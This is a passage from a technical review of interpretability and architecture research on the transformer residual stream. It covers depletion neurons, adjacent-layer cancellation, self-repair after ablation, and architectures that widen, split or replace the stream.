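In 2021, the evidence for memory management included neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, carried out a similar analysis on all the neurons of 12 newer models. These models have gated MLPs, in which each neuron takes two readings of the stream:

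output = Swish(gate reading) × linear reading × output direction

Swish is a smooth function that stays close to zero when the gate reading is negative and approaches the gate reading when that reading is large and positive, so the gate controls how much of the linear reading gets through.

Gerstner and Schütze calculated the cosine between each neuron's linear input weights and its output weights. They call a neuron an enrichment neuron if the cosine is above 0.5, which means it adds more of what it reads, and a depletion neuron if the cosine is below −0.5. Each type also has a "conditional" version, whose gate reads an unrelated direction. One enrichment neuron in OLMo-7B activates when the stream already points toward "review" as the next word, and strengthens that prediction.

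In all 12 models, the median cosine is positive in the early-middle layers and negative at the end. In Llama-3.2-3B, about a quarter of all neurons write along a direction they read, and the share reaches about half in layers 7 to 11. More than 80 percent of these neurons are conditional enrichment neurons. Judging by the weights, neurons in the first half of a model mostly reinforce the directions they read, while those in the last layers reduce them.

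Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the late depletion neurons remove attributes that the model doesn't need for predicting the next word. This removal is more likely to help the unembedding, which reads the whole stream at once, than to make room for new content, because hardly any components are left to write in the last layers.

One of their case studies relates more closely to crowding. In texts unrelated to the word "again", a depletion neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B sometimes activates when the stream points away from the direction for "again", and it weakens this negative signal. Gerstner and Schütze hypothesize that unrelated content happens to overlap with that direction. If so, the neuron reduces interference, which is unavoidable with superposition, and no component's message needs to be deleted. They have not yet tested this or their other interpretations by removing neurons.

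### Neighboring layers that cancel

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) recorded what each layer adds to the stream on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the average cosine between the additions of adjacent layers was about −0.2. If two such additions are equally long, the second cancels a fifth of the first. Additions from layers further apart did not cancel on average. The cancellation between adjacent layers was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers and did not appear in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models.

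The average may be somewhat smaller than that. Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, applied the same protocol to the study's main model and got −0.123 over the relevant layers, with the strongest pairs at −0.212. The value is clearly negative, and training clearly produces the effect. In OLMo 7B, Patrawala and colleagues found no consistent cancellation at 5 percent of training, but it had appeared by 21 percent and kept growing.

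They also tested whether the next layer responds to the write itself. When they doubled the previous layer's write in the next layer's input, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the write, the opposition weakened, and some layers wrote in favor of the missing content. The response was close to linear.

In a further analysis, the cancellation seemed to be selective. Patrawala and colleagues approximated each layer by a linear map around its current input, and found which directions the map shrinks and which it amplifies. They picked the fifty directions that carried most of the previous layer's write. Many were directions that the next layer either cancels almost completely or strengthens by about half. They interpret this as "propose and reject", in which one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. At the last part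 of "1,808,202", for example, a layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might delete the wrong ones. They say they have not tested this idea.

They also explain why saving room doesn't account well for what they found. A component that deletes content to free capacity could do so in any later layer, after several other layers had used the content. If the very next layer deletes it, only that layer has had a chance to read it.

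The recordings and the weights conflict on which layers cancel earlier content. In the recordings, cancellation is strongest in the early and middle layers, but Gerstner and Schütze examined the weights and found mostly reinforcing neurons there. Csordás and colleagues' recordings of Llama 3.1 70B conflict with the weights in the same way, with opposition in the early layers and reinforcement in the late ones.

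### Closed gates

Dam and Gopalakrishnan explain the conflict by noting that the gate function, Swish, is slightly negative for negative readings, with a minimum of −0.278. Suppose a neuron's linear weights and output weights both lie along u, and the stream contains 2u. If the gate reading is 2, Swish gives 1.76 and the neuron adds 3.52u. If the gate reading is −1, Swish gives −0.27 and the neuron adds −0.54u, so the same "reinforcing" neuron removes about a quarter of what it reads.

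Gerstner and Schütze had already described this reversal in single neurons. Dam and Gopalakrishnan added up its effect over whole layers in ten gated models. At a typical token, 62 to 83 percent of gates are closed, and 53 to 91 percent of neurons in the middle layers have input and output weights that point at least weakly in the same direction. In all ten models, the many small subtractions account for most or all of the MLP's opposition to the previous layer's write.

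The weights and recordings of early and middle layers are therefore compatible, because a layer full of neurons that look reinforcing can still reduce what it reads. The sign of a neuron's weights is a poor guide to its usual effect in gated models, but it is more informative in older models without gates. Dam and Gopalakrishnan trace the reduction in GPT-2 and Pythia-160m to active neurons whose output opposes their input, much like those that Elhage and colleagues described. Earlier research on GPT-2 also found that such neurons are mostly in early layers, the reverse of the pattern in gated models. *Closed Gates Leak* mainly measures layers between one eighth and five eighths of the way through the model, so its main measurements do not show what the depletion neurons in the top layers of gated models do.

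The other dispute is about what the next layer targets. Dam and Gopalakrishnan ran each MLP twice, with and without the previous layer's write in its input, which let them split the next layer's output along that write into three terms:

net write = attention + co-writing − damping

Co-writing is what the MLP would write in the direction of the previous layer's write even without that write, and damping is how much less it writes because that write is present. Adjacent layers cancel when damping exceeds the sum of co-writing and attention's contribution. In OLMo-1B, damping rose from 0.004 to 0.304 of the previous write during training, while co-writing stayed between 0.12 and 0.175 and attention's contribution stayed near zero.

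If the MLP specifically corrected the previous layer's write, it should damp that write more than other vectors. Dam and Gopalakrishnan compared each write with the same layer's write at a different token of the same text. In all ten gated models, the MLP damped the token's own previous write slightly less than the other token's, by a ratio of 0.88 to 0.99. After they removed a few unusually large coordinates and each layer's average output, the MLP in nine of the ten models damped a random direction and the previous write equally to within 9 percent. The two groups of directions that had suggested selective correction also appeared when they analyzed another token's write.

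This fits the example with A and B. The next layer receives a sum, and Patrawala and colleagues remarked that it is unclear how that layer could isolate one layer's contribution. It could still favor directions that the previous layer often uses for wrong guesses, but the comparisons show no sign of this on average.

Dam and Gopalakrishnan then removed the suspected cause, the negative part of the gate function, by gradually reducing it to zero while they continued training two models. They compared each model with a copy that received the same continued training with the usual function.

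| Model | Cosine at the start | Usual function | Negative part removed | Extra loss without it (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.184 | −0.170 | +0.021 | 0.165 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.222 | −0.181 | +0.148 | 0.341 |

The cancellation disappeared in both models. The extra loss could mean that damping is useful, or that the models had not finished adapting to a new activation function. In Qwen, the gap was still narrowing when training stopped. Small models that Dam and Gopalakrishnan trained from scratch did about equally well with and without the negative part, but none of them showed cancellation, even with it.

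Damping could reduce interference from old content even if it doesn't target that content specifically. Averaged over directions, a gated MLP in these models cancels 15 to 46 percent of what is already in the stream. If each layer removed 30 percent of an old write and nothing renewed it, 0.7⁵, or 17 percent, would remain after five layers, and it would interfere less with new content. This calculation can't predict what happens to a particular write, though, because damping varies widely and layers amplify between a fifth and a third of directions.

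The six erasing heads in the four-layer model seem far more selective than this, but the two findings are compatible. The heads may specialize in a few directions, while MLPs, a different kind of component, contract most of what they read. Janiak and colleagues also did not test whether the heads would cancel any other vector in the same directions, as the example suggests they would. Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested directions, not identified features, so the next layer could single out a minority of features without this showing in their averages.

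### Compensation after damage

A third group of experiments found deletion by accident. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family recalls facts in *The Hydra Effect*. When they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, a later attention layer often contributed more to the original answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the model's top answer, also lowered it less after the replacement. In the middle layers, where these effects were strongest, the two changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost score.

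McGrath and colleagues suggest that the MLPs play an "erasure/memory-management role", and they use a toy model to separate erasure from self-repair. Suppose an early component contributes 5 to a score. In pure erasure, a later component contributes −5, so the total is 0. If an experimenter removes the early component, the later one has nothing to cancel and the total is still 0. In pure self-repair, the later component contributes 5 only if the early one fails, so the total is 5 either way. Removing the early component leaves the score unchanged in both cases, so the two mechanisms can be distinguished only in the intact run.

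Rushing and Nanda extended the experiments to individual heads and ordinary training text. Compensation was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. Final normalization caused part of it. Suppose one head supplies 0.5 of an answer's score of 10, and removing the head shortens the stream vector by 2 percent. Normalization then scales up what remains, so the score becomes about 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a loss of 0.31 instead of 0.5. In their measurements, this rescaling offset very roughly 30 percent of a head's direct effect.

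Another part of the self-repair came from a small number of neurons that normally cancel some of the head's contribution. If the head contributes x and a neuron responds with −0.7x, the two add 0.3x to the score. Removing the head also removes the neuron's −0.7x, so the score falls by 0.3x instead of x. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. Which neurons did this varied from prompt to prompt. In one model, no single neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16 percent of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda warn that some self-repair may be a by-product of forcing the model into a state it never normally reaches.

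*Every Ablation Is a Dose* tests whether such components switch on after damage or were opposing the signal all along. The main task was to judge statements true or false. In each of four models, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the signal for the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons in steps from their normal value toward the value they take for the opposite verdict, and measured how other neurons and directions contributed at each step. A backup mechanism should stay inactive until the signal is weak enough and then start up. A component that always opposes the signal in proportion to its strength should instead give a straight line:

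contribution = baseline + slope × strength of the signal

Of the 81 directions that the main neurons could affect, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and of these, 52 opposed the signal and 16 passed it on. Lines fitted to three steps predicted the others with a typical error of 9 percent of the range. Final normalization explained at most 4.5 percent of the compensation that the researchers checked. Most of the apparent repair in this task is therefore the release of existing opposition. The proportion of directions that opposed the signal may be unusual, since the researchers chose directions that promote or suppress words connected with truth and falsity. In a second task, where GPT-2 small completed sentences containing two names, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach also followed a straight line, and all seven opposed the signal.

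These experiments are better evidence of counterbalancing than of memory management. The late MLPs in Chinchilla reduce the score of the leading answer just before the unembedding uses it. Memory management would be expected to remove content that is no longer useful, but the leading answer is the content most needed at that point.

### Reasons for writing a negative

A component that writes −5u may be doing one of several things, and the numbers alone don't show which. If 5u represents a wrong guess, such as "thousand" in a number that turns out to be in the millions, the write is a correction. If u is the direction of the leading answer, a smaller negative write can calibrate the prediction by making the model less confident. A component may also suppress u only under a certain condition. For instance, earlier research on GPT-2 found a head that lowers the score of a word when the model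 is about to repeat it from the text. Finally, 5u may be correct content that no later component needs, and removing it makes room for something else.

Only the last of these is memory management in Elhage and colleagues' sense. The deletions in Merrill and Sabharwal's proof don't qualify, because their purpose is to prevent confusion between passes, not to free room. Content can also disappear from view without a negative write, as the list words did when the category changed.

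If a wrong guess were not erased, later components would use it as if it were correct, whereas content that merely takes up room would interfere with another message that needs the same direction. Suppose A's 3u has served its purpose and component C later writes 4u as a new message. Without an eraser, C's reader gets 7 instead of 4. Having C and its reader use a different direction would solve this problem, but it would not correct a wrong guess.

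### Showing that scarcity is the cause

That difference suggests an experiment. Researchers would need an eraser that removes content after other components have used it, and a later message that uses the same directions. They could hide the old content from the eraser, as Janiak and colleagues did, and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. Then they could add spare coordinates to the stream and edit the weights so that the later message uses those instead. If the eraser was making room, the model should now predict well without the erasure. If the predictions remain worse, the eraser was probably doing something else.

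Even a positive result would show only what the eraser does in a finished model. To show that scarcity leads models to learn deletion, researchers would have to train models that differ in stream width but have the same data and numbers of layers, heads and neurons. If scarcity is the cause, erasure should decrease as the stream gets wider. Existing models of different sizes are a poor substitute because the wider ones usually also have more heads and neurons writing to the stream. Wider models may also learn more from the same data, so the models compared should have equal loss.

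The researchers would also have to subtract the general damping that closed gates cause. Otherwise, any change in how strongly MLPs contract the whole stream would look like a change in housekeeping. They could get a baseline by comparing each write with the same layer's write at another token, as Dam and Gopalakrishnan did. Testing a model that can erase more easily, such as the one with a built-in erase operation in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), would not be enough on its own, because the model could use that operation for any of the purposes above.

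No existing study meets these conditions. The capacity formulas give some reason to expect deletion to help, but only modestly. A component that uses its output to erase content also can't use that output to write something new.

### Is there a thing being kept?

Words like "housekeeping" and "memory management" suggest a store separate from the components that manage it. Deletion does require the stream to persist, since −5u can cancel an earlier 5u only if the model has carried the 5u forward. But someone who thinks the stream is only a relation can describe the same events as links between components. The reader of u receives 3 from A, 2 from B and −5 from the eraser, which sum to 0. Alternatively, A affects the reader through a direct path worth 3 and a path through the eraser worth −3. Both descriptions predict what the reader does without referring to a store, and they work equally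 well for correction, calibration and conditional suppression, in which one component counters another.

Deletion that makes room would be harder to explain this way. The list of links would still contain the −5, but it would be there because C's message has to pass through the same limited set of numbers, which is a fact about the shared medium. Proof that scarcity causes deletion would therefore support the view that the stream is a medium with a capacity of its own. It would not show that the stream is a thing with its own causal powers, because heads and neurons would still do all the removing.

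Removal alone doesn't imply that a medium is short of room. The liver and kidneys clear most insulin from the blood within minutes, although the blood could hold far more. Otherwise, the liver, muscle and fat would keep responding to a meal that was over. Some erasers in transformers may likewise keep later components from acting on old information, which would be just as useful if the stream had plenty of room.

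## What happens when the stream is widened, split or replaced

The direct way to test whether the width of the stream limits a model is to train models that differ only in that width. Studying finished models can't answer the question directly, because training has fitted their weights to the width they have. The test is hard to run with ordinary transformers, because the stream's width also sets the size of nearly every weight matrix. Mak and Flanigan calculate that doubling the stream of a model shaped like GPT-2 medium doubles its parameters and increases its arithmetic per example by about 94 percent. If the wider model predicts better, the extra weights could be the reason. Several new architectures avoid this problem by separating the size of the stream from the size of the components. Others change how components write to the stream, or replace the running sum with something else.

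### Widening the stream alone

In Mak and Flanigan's Residual Matrix Transformer, the stream at each position is a table whose rows are 64 numbers long. A head reads weighted sums of the rows, using short key vectors with one weight per row instead of large input matrices. It writes by adding its output to every row, scaled by that row's weight in another key vector.

Suppose a table has two rows, (5, 0, 1) and (2, 2, 0). A head with the key (1, 0) reads the first row exactly, while a head with the key (0.6, 0.8) reads a blend of both, (4.6, 1.6, 0.6). Overlapping keys cause interference, as overlapping directions do in an ordinary stream. More rows leave room for more keys that don't overlap. Doubling the number of rows barely affects the rest of the model and adds less than one percent to the parameters and arithmetic.

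The largest model of this kind had the dimensions of GPT-2 medium and a stream four times as large. It needed 58 percent fewer arithmetic operations (FLOPs), 25 percent fewer parameters and 41 percent fewer training tokens to match the lowest loss of a comparable transformer, but it took 4 percent longer to train because each step ran more slowly. These savings reflect two changes. The model has a wider stream, and it also replaces the heads' matrices with short keys, which saves parameters and arithmetic at any stream width.

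Two further experiments separate the effects of the changes. When the new model and a transformer had streams of the same size, their losses were almost equal (3.42 and 3.43). Mak and Flanigan then trained six versions of the new model with streams of 384 to 4,096 numbers. The heads and MLPs did the same computations in all six, and the total parameters and arithmetic differed by less than one percent. Each increase in stream size lowered the loss. The 4,096-number version reached the final loss of the 768-number version (GPT-2 small's width) with 23 percent fewer FLOPs and 25 percent fewer tokens.

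This is the cleanest evidence that a model could use a wider stream than the ordinary one. It doesn't completely isolate the effect of capacity, because a wider table might also be easier to train. In Mak and Flanigan's formulas, the number of rows affects how reading and writing rescale signals and gradients at the start of training. The models are also small, with at most 405 million parameters.

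### Parallel lanes

Hyper-Connections widen the stream differently, by giving each position several vectors, or lanes, of the usual width d. The four lanes of DeepSeek-V4 are a version of this design. It works as follows:

1. The model copies the embedding into every lane.
2. Before each attention or MLP layer, it computes a weighted sum of the lanes. The layer receives only this sum, which has width d, so its weight matrices do not grow.
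3. The model mixes the lanes, replacing each with a weighted sum of all of them.
4. It adds the layer's output to each lane, multiplied by a separate write weight for that lane.

If X holds the lanes as rows, r the read weights, M the mixing weights, w the write weights and F the layer, the update is

X′ = MX + w F(rX)

In the dynamic version, the model computes r, M and w afresh for each token.

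Suppose two lanes hold one number each, 4 and 2. A layer reads only the first lane, so it receives 4, and it outputs 3. Mixing keeps 90 percent of each lane and adds 10 percent of the other, which gives 3.8 and 2.2. If the write weights are 0 and 1, the layer's output is added only to the second lane, and the lanes end up as 3.8 and 5.2.

Unrestricted mixing can make training unstable. If each of 60 mixing steps enlarged a signal by 10 percent, it would grow about 300-fold. The constrained form, mHC, allows only mixing weights that are never negative and whose rows and columns each sum to one. Mixing then leaves the average of the lanes unchanged, as in the example, where it is 3 before and after. Alimaskina, Kazarian and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream Residual Computation in Diffusion Language Models*, show what this implies for the whole update:

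new average = old average + v F(rX)

Here v is the average write weight. In the example, the average rises from 3 to 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5. A model with several lanes therefore still contains something very similar to the ordinary running sum. In the models that Alimaskina and colleagues trained, the unembedding reads only this average, so differences among the lanes affect the output only by changing what the layers before it read.

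Extra lanes add both room and learned weights that control how strongly each layer writes. To separate the two effects, Alimaskina and colleagues trained a version with the learned weights but only one lane. They used masked diffusion language models, which fill in many hidden words at once instead of predicting the next one. All the models had about 337 million parameters and were trained on the same 3.5 billion tokens. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss.

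| Model | Reduction in perplexity compared with an ordinary stream |
|---|---|
| One lane with learned weights | 2.50% |
| Two lanes | 5.71% |

So about 43 percent of the improvement in loss came without a second lane. Adding a third or fourth lane lowered perplexity by only about half a percent beyond the two-lane result. If width were the main limit, we would expect doubling the lanes from two to four to help more, although the learned weights may also use the extra width poorly.

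For ordinary next-word prediction, *Deep Delta Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of 2.8364 for a four-lane model the size of GPT-2 small and 2.8543 for a standard one. The difference again includes the effects of both extra room and learned weights.

### When the stream has to carry noise

Lanes made a much bigger difference in an experiment with image generators by Liang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers*. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. During training, the model receives a mixture of a clean image x and noise ε,

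z = tx + (1 − t)ε

where t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no noise). The network can learn to predict the clean image, or the "velocity" x − ε. The two are interchangeable in principle because the velocity equals (x − z)/(1 − t), so a model that predicts x can obtain the velocity by combining its prediction with the input z.

When the network predicts the clean image, the stream can drop the noise because the formula supplies the noisy input directly, whereas predicting velocity requires the stream to preserve the noise all the way to the output. The transformer cuts the image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, each described by 768 numbers. For clean patches, 90 percent of the variance lies along 8 directions, compared with 668 for velocity.

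Liang and colleagues predicted that velocity would benefit more from a wider stream. They tested this with four-lane mHC, keeping the number of parameters and the amount of arithmetic nearly constant, on pixels and on image features from another network, DINOv2. They scored the generated images by FID, which compares their statistics with those of real images (lower is better).

| What the network predicts | Ordinary stream (FID) | Four lanes (FID) |
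|---|---|---|
| Clean image, pixels | 10.19 | 9.78 |
| Velocity, pixels | 139.83 | 25.36 |
| Clean image, DINOv2 features | 5.50 | 3.93 |
| Velocity, DINOv2 features | 16.56 | 3.98 |

If four lanes only made training easier, we would expect them to help both kinds of prediction about equally. For pixels, the contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because the clean-image model already worked well and had less to gain. But another experiment supports the explanation. Liang and colleagues applied a reversible transformation to the clean patches that spread their variance evenly over all directions. Predicting clean images then failed too, with an FID of 132.95, as expected if success depends on having few directions to carry.

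However, the stream's size is only one factor. Liang and colleagues assigned each of the four lanes one quarter of each patch, and FID fell from 25.4 to 13.2. Fixed connections without mixing lowered it to 11.5, and giving each coordinate its own read and write weights lowered it to 10.1. The stream held the same number of values throughout, so these gains came from how it was organized.

Liang and colleagues found that an even simpler change also worked. They kept the ordinary single stream and added one learned number that controls how much of the input goes directly to the output. The velocity model then reached an FID of 9.99, because this direct link removed the need to carry the noise through every layer. So the ordinary stream was too narrow only for the combination of jobs it had in the original design. An extra lane that the layers mostly leave unchanged would act much like this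 direct link, which may be part of why four lanes helped.

### A narrower stream

Attention makes the result of narrowing the stream hard to interpret. In one toy setup, small transformers learned to predict sequences in which a hidden coin flip mattered for a while and then became irrelevant. The stream still held the result of the flip after it stopped mattering. Deleting the result while it mattered raised the loss sharply, but deleting it afterward did not affect the predictions.

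Narrowing the stream did not by itself make the models drop this useless information, probably because heads could recompute it at every position from the earlier tokens without having to store it between positions. When there were many irrelevant coins, narrower models did drop some, starting with the oldest. This fits a capacity limit, but the heads may have just stopped fetching the old coins, without any component erasing them.

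### Overwriting instead of adding

Zhang and colleagues build the removal of old content into the architecture. Their update rule is

x′ = x + β(v − k · x)k

Here k is a direction of length 1 that comes from the layer's output, and k · x is how much the stream already contains along k. The target value is v, and β is a gate between 0 and 2. Suppose the stream is (3, 4), k is (1, 0) and v is 5. With β = 1, the stream becomes (5, 4), so the new value replaces the old one. With β = 0.5, it moves halfway, to (4, 4). Ordinary addition of 5 along k would have given (8, 4).

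The single-vector version keeps the stream at its usual width, so extra room cannot explain any benefit. Another variant stores four values for each of the stream's d features but leaves the components at their usual size. Zhang and colleagues also trained "write-only" versions, which use the same parts but do not subtract k · x, to isolate the effect of erasure. All these models were the size of GPT-2 small and trained on 49 billion tokens.

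| Stream | Ordinary addition | Overwriting | Write-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual width | 2.8543 | 2.8482 | 2.8608 |
| Four values per feature | (not applicable) | 2.8329 | 2.8406 |

At the usual width, overwriting lowered the loss by only 0.0061, and by 0.0014 in a larger model. Widening the stream brought most of the improvement. Without overwriting, the wider model's loss was 0.0137 lower than the standard model's, and overwriting lowered it by another 0.0077. The wider model also has a learned step that combines the stream's values into a layer's input, so the extra width may not account for all of the 0.0137.

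Removing erasure worsened performance by 0.0126 at the usual width and by 0.0077 in the wider stream, which is consistent with components erasing to free room. But each figure comes from a single training run, so the difference of 0.005 could be chance. The write-only rule is also an imperfect control, because its single-vector version limits each write to a length below 8. Ordinary components have no such limit, which may be why this version did worse than the standard model. The experiment therefore shows that comparing old and new values is useful within this design, but it is only weak evidence that ordinary models delete content because they lack room.

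The update also complicates the algebra, because each later layer multiplies part of the old content by 1 − β. A list of links from early to late layers would have to include every overwrite between them, and the directions and gates of those overwrites depend on the input text.

### A separate stream for the answer

A single stream holds both the model's intermediate work and the answer that the unembedding reads. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* tests whether this double role causes massive activations, an extreme form of the outlier coordinates that Dettmers found. These activations are values in a few coordinates of large models that can be thousands of times the median, usually at the first token. They change little from text to text, and setting even a few of them to zero can make a model fail.

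The test uses an architecture called Ledger Residuals, which gives each position an erasable stream D and a protected stream C:

D′ = D − a(k · D)k + b × (layer output)

C′ = C + c × P(D′)

The first equation removes some of what lies along a learned direction k and adds new content, in amounts set by the gates a and b. The second applies a learned transformation P to the erasable stream, D, and adds the result to the protected stream, C, in an amount set by the gate c. Layers read mainly from D. By the end of training, the unembedding reads only from C, whose old content no layer can erase.

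If massive activations came from the double role, C should have none. The table shows results from the stream that the unembedding reads, for models with 290 million parameters and similar losses. Concentration is the size of the dominant coordinate at the first token relative to its average size over all tokens.

| Model | Largest coordinate relative to the median | Concentration on the first token | Layers in which the same coordinate dominates |
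|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.3 | 1.01 | 92% |
| Standard with normalized queries and keys | 6.8 | 0.13 | 50% |
| Protected stream | 7.0 | 3.36 | 58% |
| Protected stream with a stronger penalty on additions | 6.3 | 4.69 | 96% |

The protected stream had smaller outliers than the standard model, but they were more concentrated on the first token. Penalizing additions to the stream increased this concentration. The paper interprets this as evidence that massive activations have a function and that models recreate them wherever the answer is read from.

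Part of the result may have a simpler explanation, which is that C inherited the outlier instead of rebuilding it. The protected stream consists of transformed copies of the erasable one, P starts out copying its input unchanged, and the same coordinate, number 22, dominates both streams. Training could have removed the outlier through P but did not, which is some evidence that the outlier is useful, or at least harmless. The standard model is also an odd baseline, because its outlier was no larger at the first token than elsewhere. The experiment makes it less likely that competition between working space and answer is the only cause, but it used small models and one training run per design.

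The two-lane diffusion language models learned to use their lanes for different purposes without being explicitly trained to. Alimaskina and colleagues found that early layers store information about each position in one lane. The next layers do only 6 percent of their reading and 3 percent of their writing in this "preserved" lane, and the rest in the other, "evolving" lane. Late layers start reading the preserved lane again.

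To check that the old content was still usable, they replaced the preserved lane halfway through the model with its own value from the first layers. The loss rose by no more than 0.006. Using the early value from another position did much more damage, and restoring the correct value removed at least 95 percent of that damage. The preserved lane therefore holds specific information that later layers use.

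To trace how visible words influence hidden ones, they then hid a visible word, which made the model worse at guessing another hidden word. Next, they restored the evolving lane to its values from the original run at the guessed word's position. Restoring it early in the model reversed 5.9 percent of the decline, and restoring it halfway through reversed 88.9 percent. Evidence had therefore accumulated in the evolving lane, while the other lane kept the early state.

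In an ordinary stream, the accumulating evidence and the stored state would share d dimensions, and the evidence could interfere with the state. Extra capacity is therefore a plausible reason why the second lane helped, though well-organized dimensions could prevent interference without increasing the total. Part of the benefit also came from better routing. A simpler two-lane model, with no mixing and with read and write patterns that depended only on whether a word was hidden, achieved half of the second lane's improvement.

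### Looking up earlier outputs

Attention Residuals replace the running sum itself. The Kimi Team (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, lets each layer choose among the separate outputs of earlier layers at the same position, much as attention chooses among positions. *Depth Memory* (2026) and *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026) both give the rule as

input to layer l = α₀e + α₁o₁ + … + αₗ₋₁oₗ₋₁

where e is the embedding and the o's are earlier outputs. To set the weights, the model normalizes each earlier output, takes its dot product with a query vector that layer l has learned, and applies softmax. The weights depend on the token because the outputs do.

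Suppose the embedding is (2, 0) and the first two layers output (0, 4) and (0, −3). An ordinary third layer receives their sum, (2, 1), which doesn't show that the second coordinate was once 4. With lookup weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 on the embedding and the two outputs, the third layer receives (0.2, 2.9), which is mostly the first layer's output. Another layer can use different weights. A layer that doesn't need the −3 can give it little weight, so no component has to delete it.

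Storing each layer's output separately greatly increases how much information the model keeps available. In the 2021 example of a 50-layer model, the lower half had 100 neurons for every dimension of the stream. If the model keeps the embedding and the separate outputs of 25 attention and 25 MLP layers, it stores 51 vectors instead of one, so the ratio falls to about two neurons per stored number. But each layer still receives a single vector of width d, and interference can return when that vector combines several outputs.

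Keeping every output takes a lot of memory, so large models usually use blocks. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that adds outputs in the ordinary way within blocks of eight layers, counting attention and MLP layers separately. Later layers can draw selectively on the sums of completed blocks and the partial sum of the current one. Raschka explains in *attention residuals* that memory then grows with the number of blocks instead of the number of layers. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) combines block lookups with four lanes, so the two approaches are compatible.

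The Kimi Team trained a model with 48 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active per token, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Lookups improved performance on every task the team evaluated, and also made the sizes of layer outputs and gradients more even across layers. The better results could therefore come from easier training as well as access to more information.

In *Delta Attention Residuals*, Luo, Cai and Hu (2026) got a different result with their own implementation. Lookups helped a model of 220 million parameters but raised perplexity by 6.9 percent at about 1 billion parameters and by 6.6 percent at 7.6 billion. Luo and colleagues attribute the increases to sources that are too similar. When a layer chooses among running totals, neighboring totals share most of their content. In deep layers, the largest lookup weight fell to about 0.2.

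That explanation doesn't fit the rule in *Depth Memory* and *Dual Attention Residuals*, where the sources are individual outputs, not running totals. Training length may matter more. The 7.6-billion-parameter models were trained on about 1.3 billion tokens, roughly a thousandth of what the Kimi Team used, so the results show how the designs compare early in training.

Luo and colleagues' alternative keeps the running sum and adds a weighted selection of earlier changes to it before each layer reads:

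input to layer l = running sum + weighted selection of earlier changes

The new version lowered perplexity at every size tested, from 38.71 to 36.83 in the smallest model and from 17.43 to 16.00 in the largest. It differs from the lookup model in what it selects from and in keeping the sum, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered. At 1 billion parameters, keeping every change as a separate source took 77.7 gigabytes per processor, compared with 22.5 for the running sum, and cut training speed by about two thirds. Grouping changes into blocks gave nearly the same perplexity with 28.4 gigabytes.

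### Charging for communication

Instead of changing how much the stream can hold, one can limit what components write to it. Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, did this in small vision transformers that classify images into 100 categories. Each patch, like a token, has its own stream, which is 192 numbers wide. Murphy put a bottleneck on each of the 36 heads. It turns the head's output into a noisy code and then back into a vector, which the head writes to the stream. Training minimizes

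classification error + β × information in the codes

The information term is an upper limit on how much the codes reveal about the heads' outputs. Raising β makes communication more expensive.

Models without attention classified 69.2 percent of images correctly, compared with 78.2 percent for ordinary models. Accuracy rose by one or two points with about one nat (1.44 bits) of information for every ten patches, and by roughly two more with about one nat per patch. Much of the benefit of attention therefore required very little communication. When there was no penalty on information, accuracy was within about one point of an ordinary model's, so adding the bottlenecks did little harm in itself.

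Unlike the others, this experiment restricts only what heads bring in from other positions. The MLPs write freely, and each stream keeps its full width from layer to layer. The task also needs little information, since naming one of 100 categories takes at most 4.6 nats. A language model that has to copy names and track arguments could need far more. *Transformers as Communication Systems* applies the same method to self-supervised learning, which has no fixed categories and may be a harder test.

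### Is the stream an entity or a role?

These architectures all let later layers use what earlier layers have computed, but they store it in different ways. Successful replacements show that transformers in general don't need a single running sum. The running sum in GPT-2 could still be a real part of that model rather than only a relation, just as the heart is a real organ even though a heart-lung machine can do its job during surgery.

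The elimination test is whether direct links could replace the stream without loss. Full Attention Residuals come close to providing such links, since each layer has a separate weight for every earlier output. But the model still has to store those outputs, and raising the weight of one lowers the others. The links also deliver a single vector of width d, in which the outputs can interfere. So even this design has a shared medium, but it begins only where a layer reads. Before that, earlier outputs don't have to share the same d numbers.

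The persistence test has a different result for each design. With mHC, the average of the lanes persists and changes by addition, like an ordinary stream. The individual lanes also persist, but their roles are not tied to particular lanes. In Alimaskina and colleagues' smaller two-lane model, the second lane preserved early content, while in a separately trained billion-parameter model the first lane did. With full Attention Residuals, each output persists unchanged and the collection grows, but no single vector of width d continues from layer to layer while its contents change, so these models have no residual stream between layers if the term means such a vector.

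Whether this matters depends on the phenomenon being explained, as Kaiser's account of mechanisms would suggest. A general explanation of how transformers pass information upward can describe the role and leave open what fills it. But to explain why a velocity model with an ordinary stream fails, we have to mention that the same vector carries both the noise and the features the layers compute. The direct link from input to output solved the problem by giving the noise another route, and it is hard to explain why that worked without treating the original route as having its own limits.
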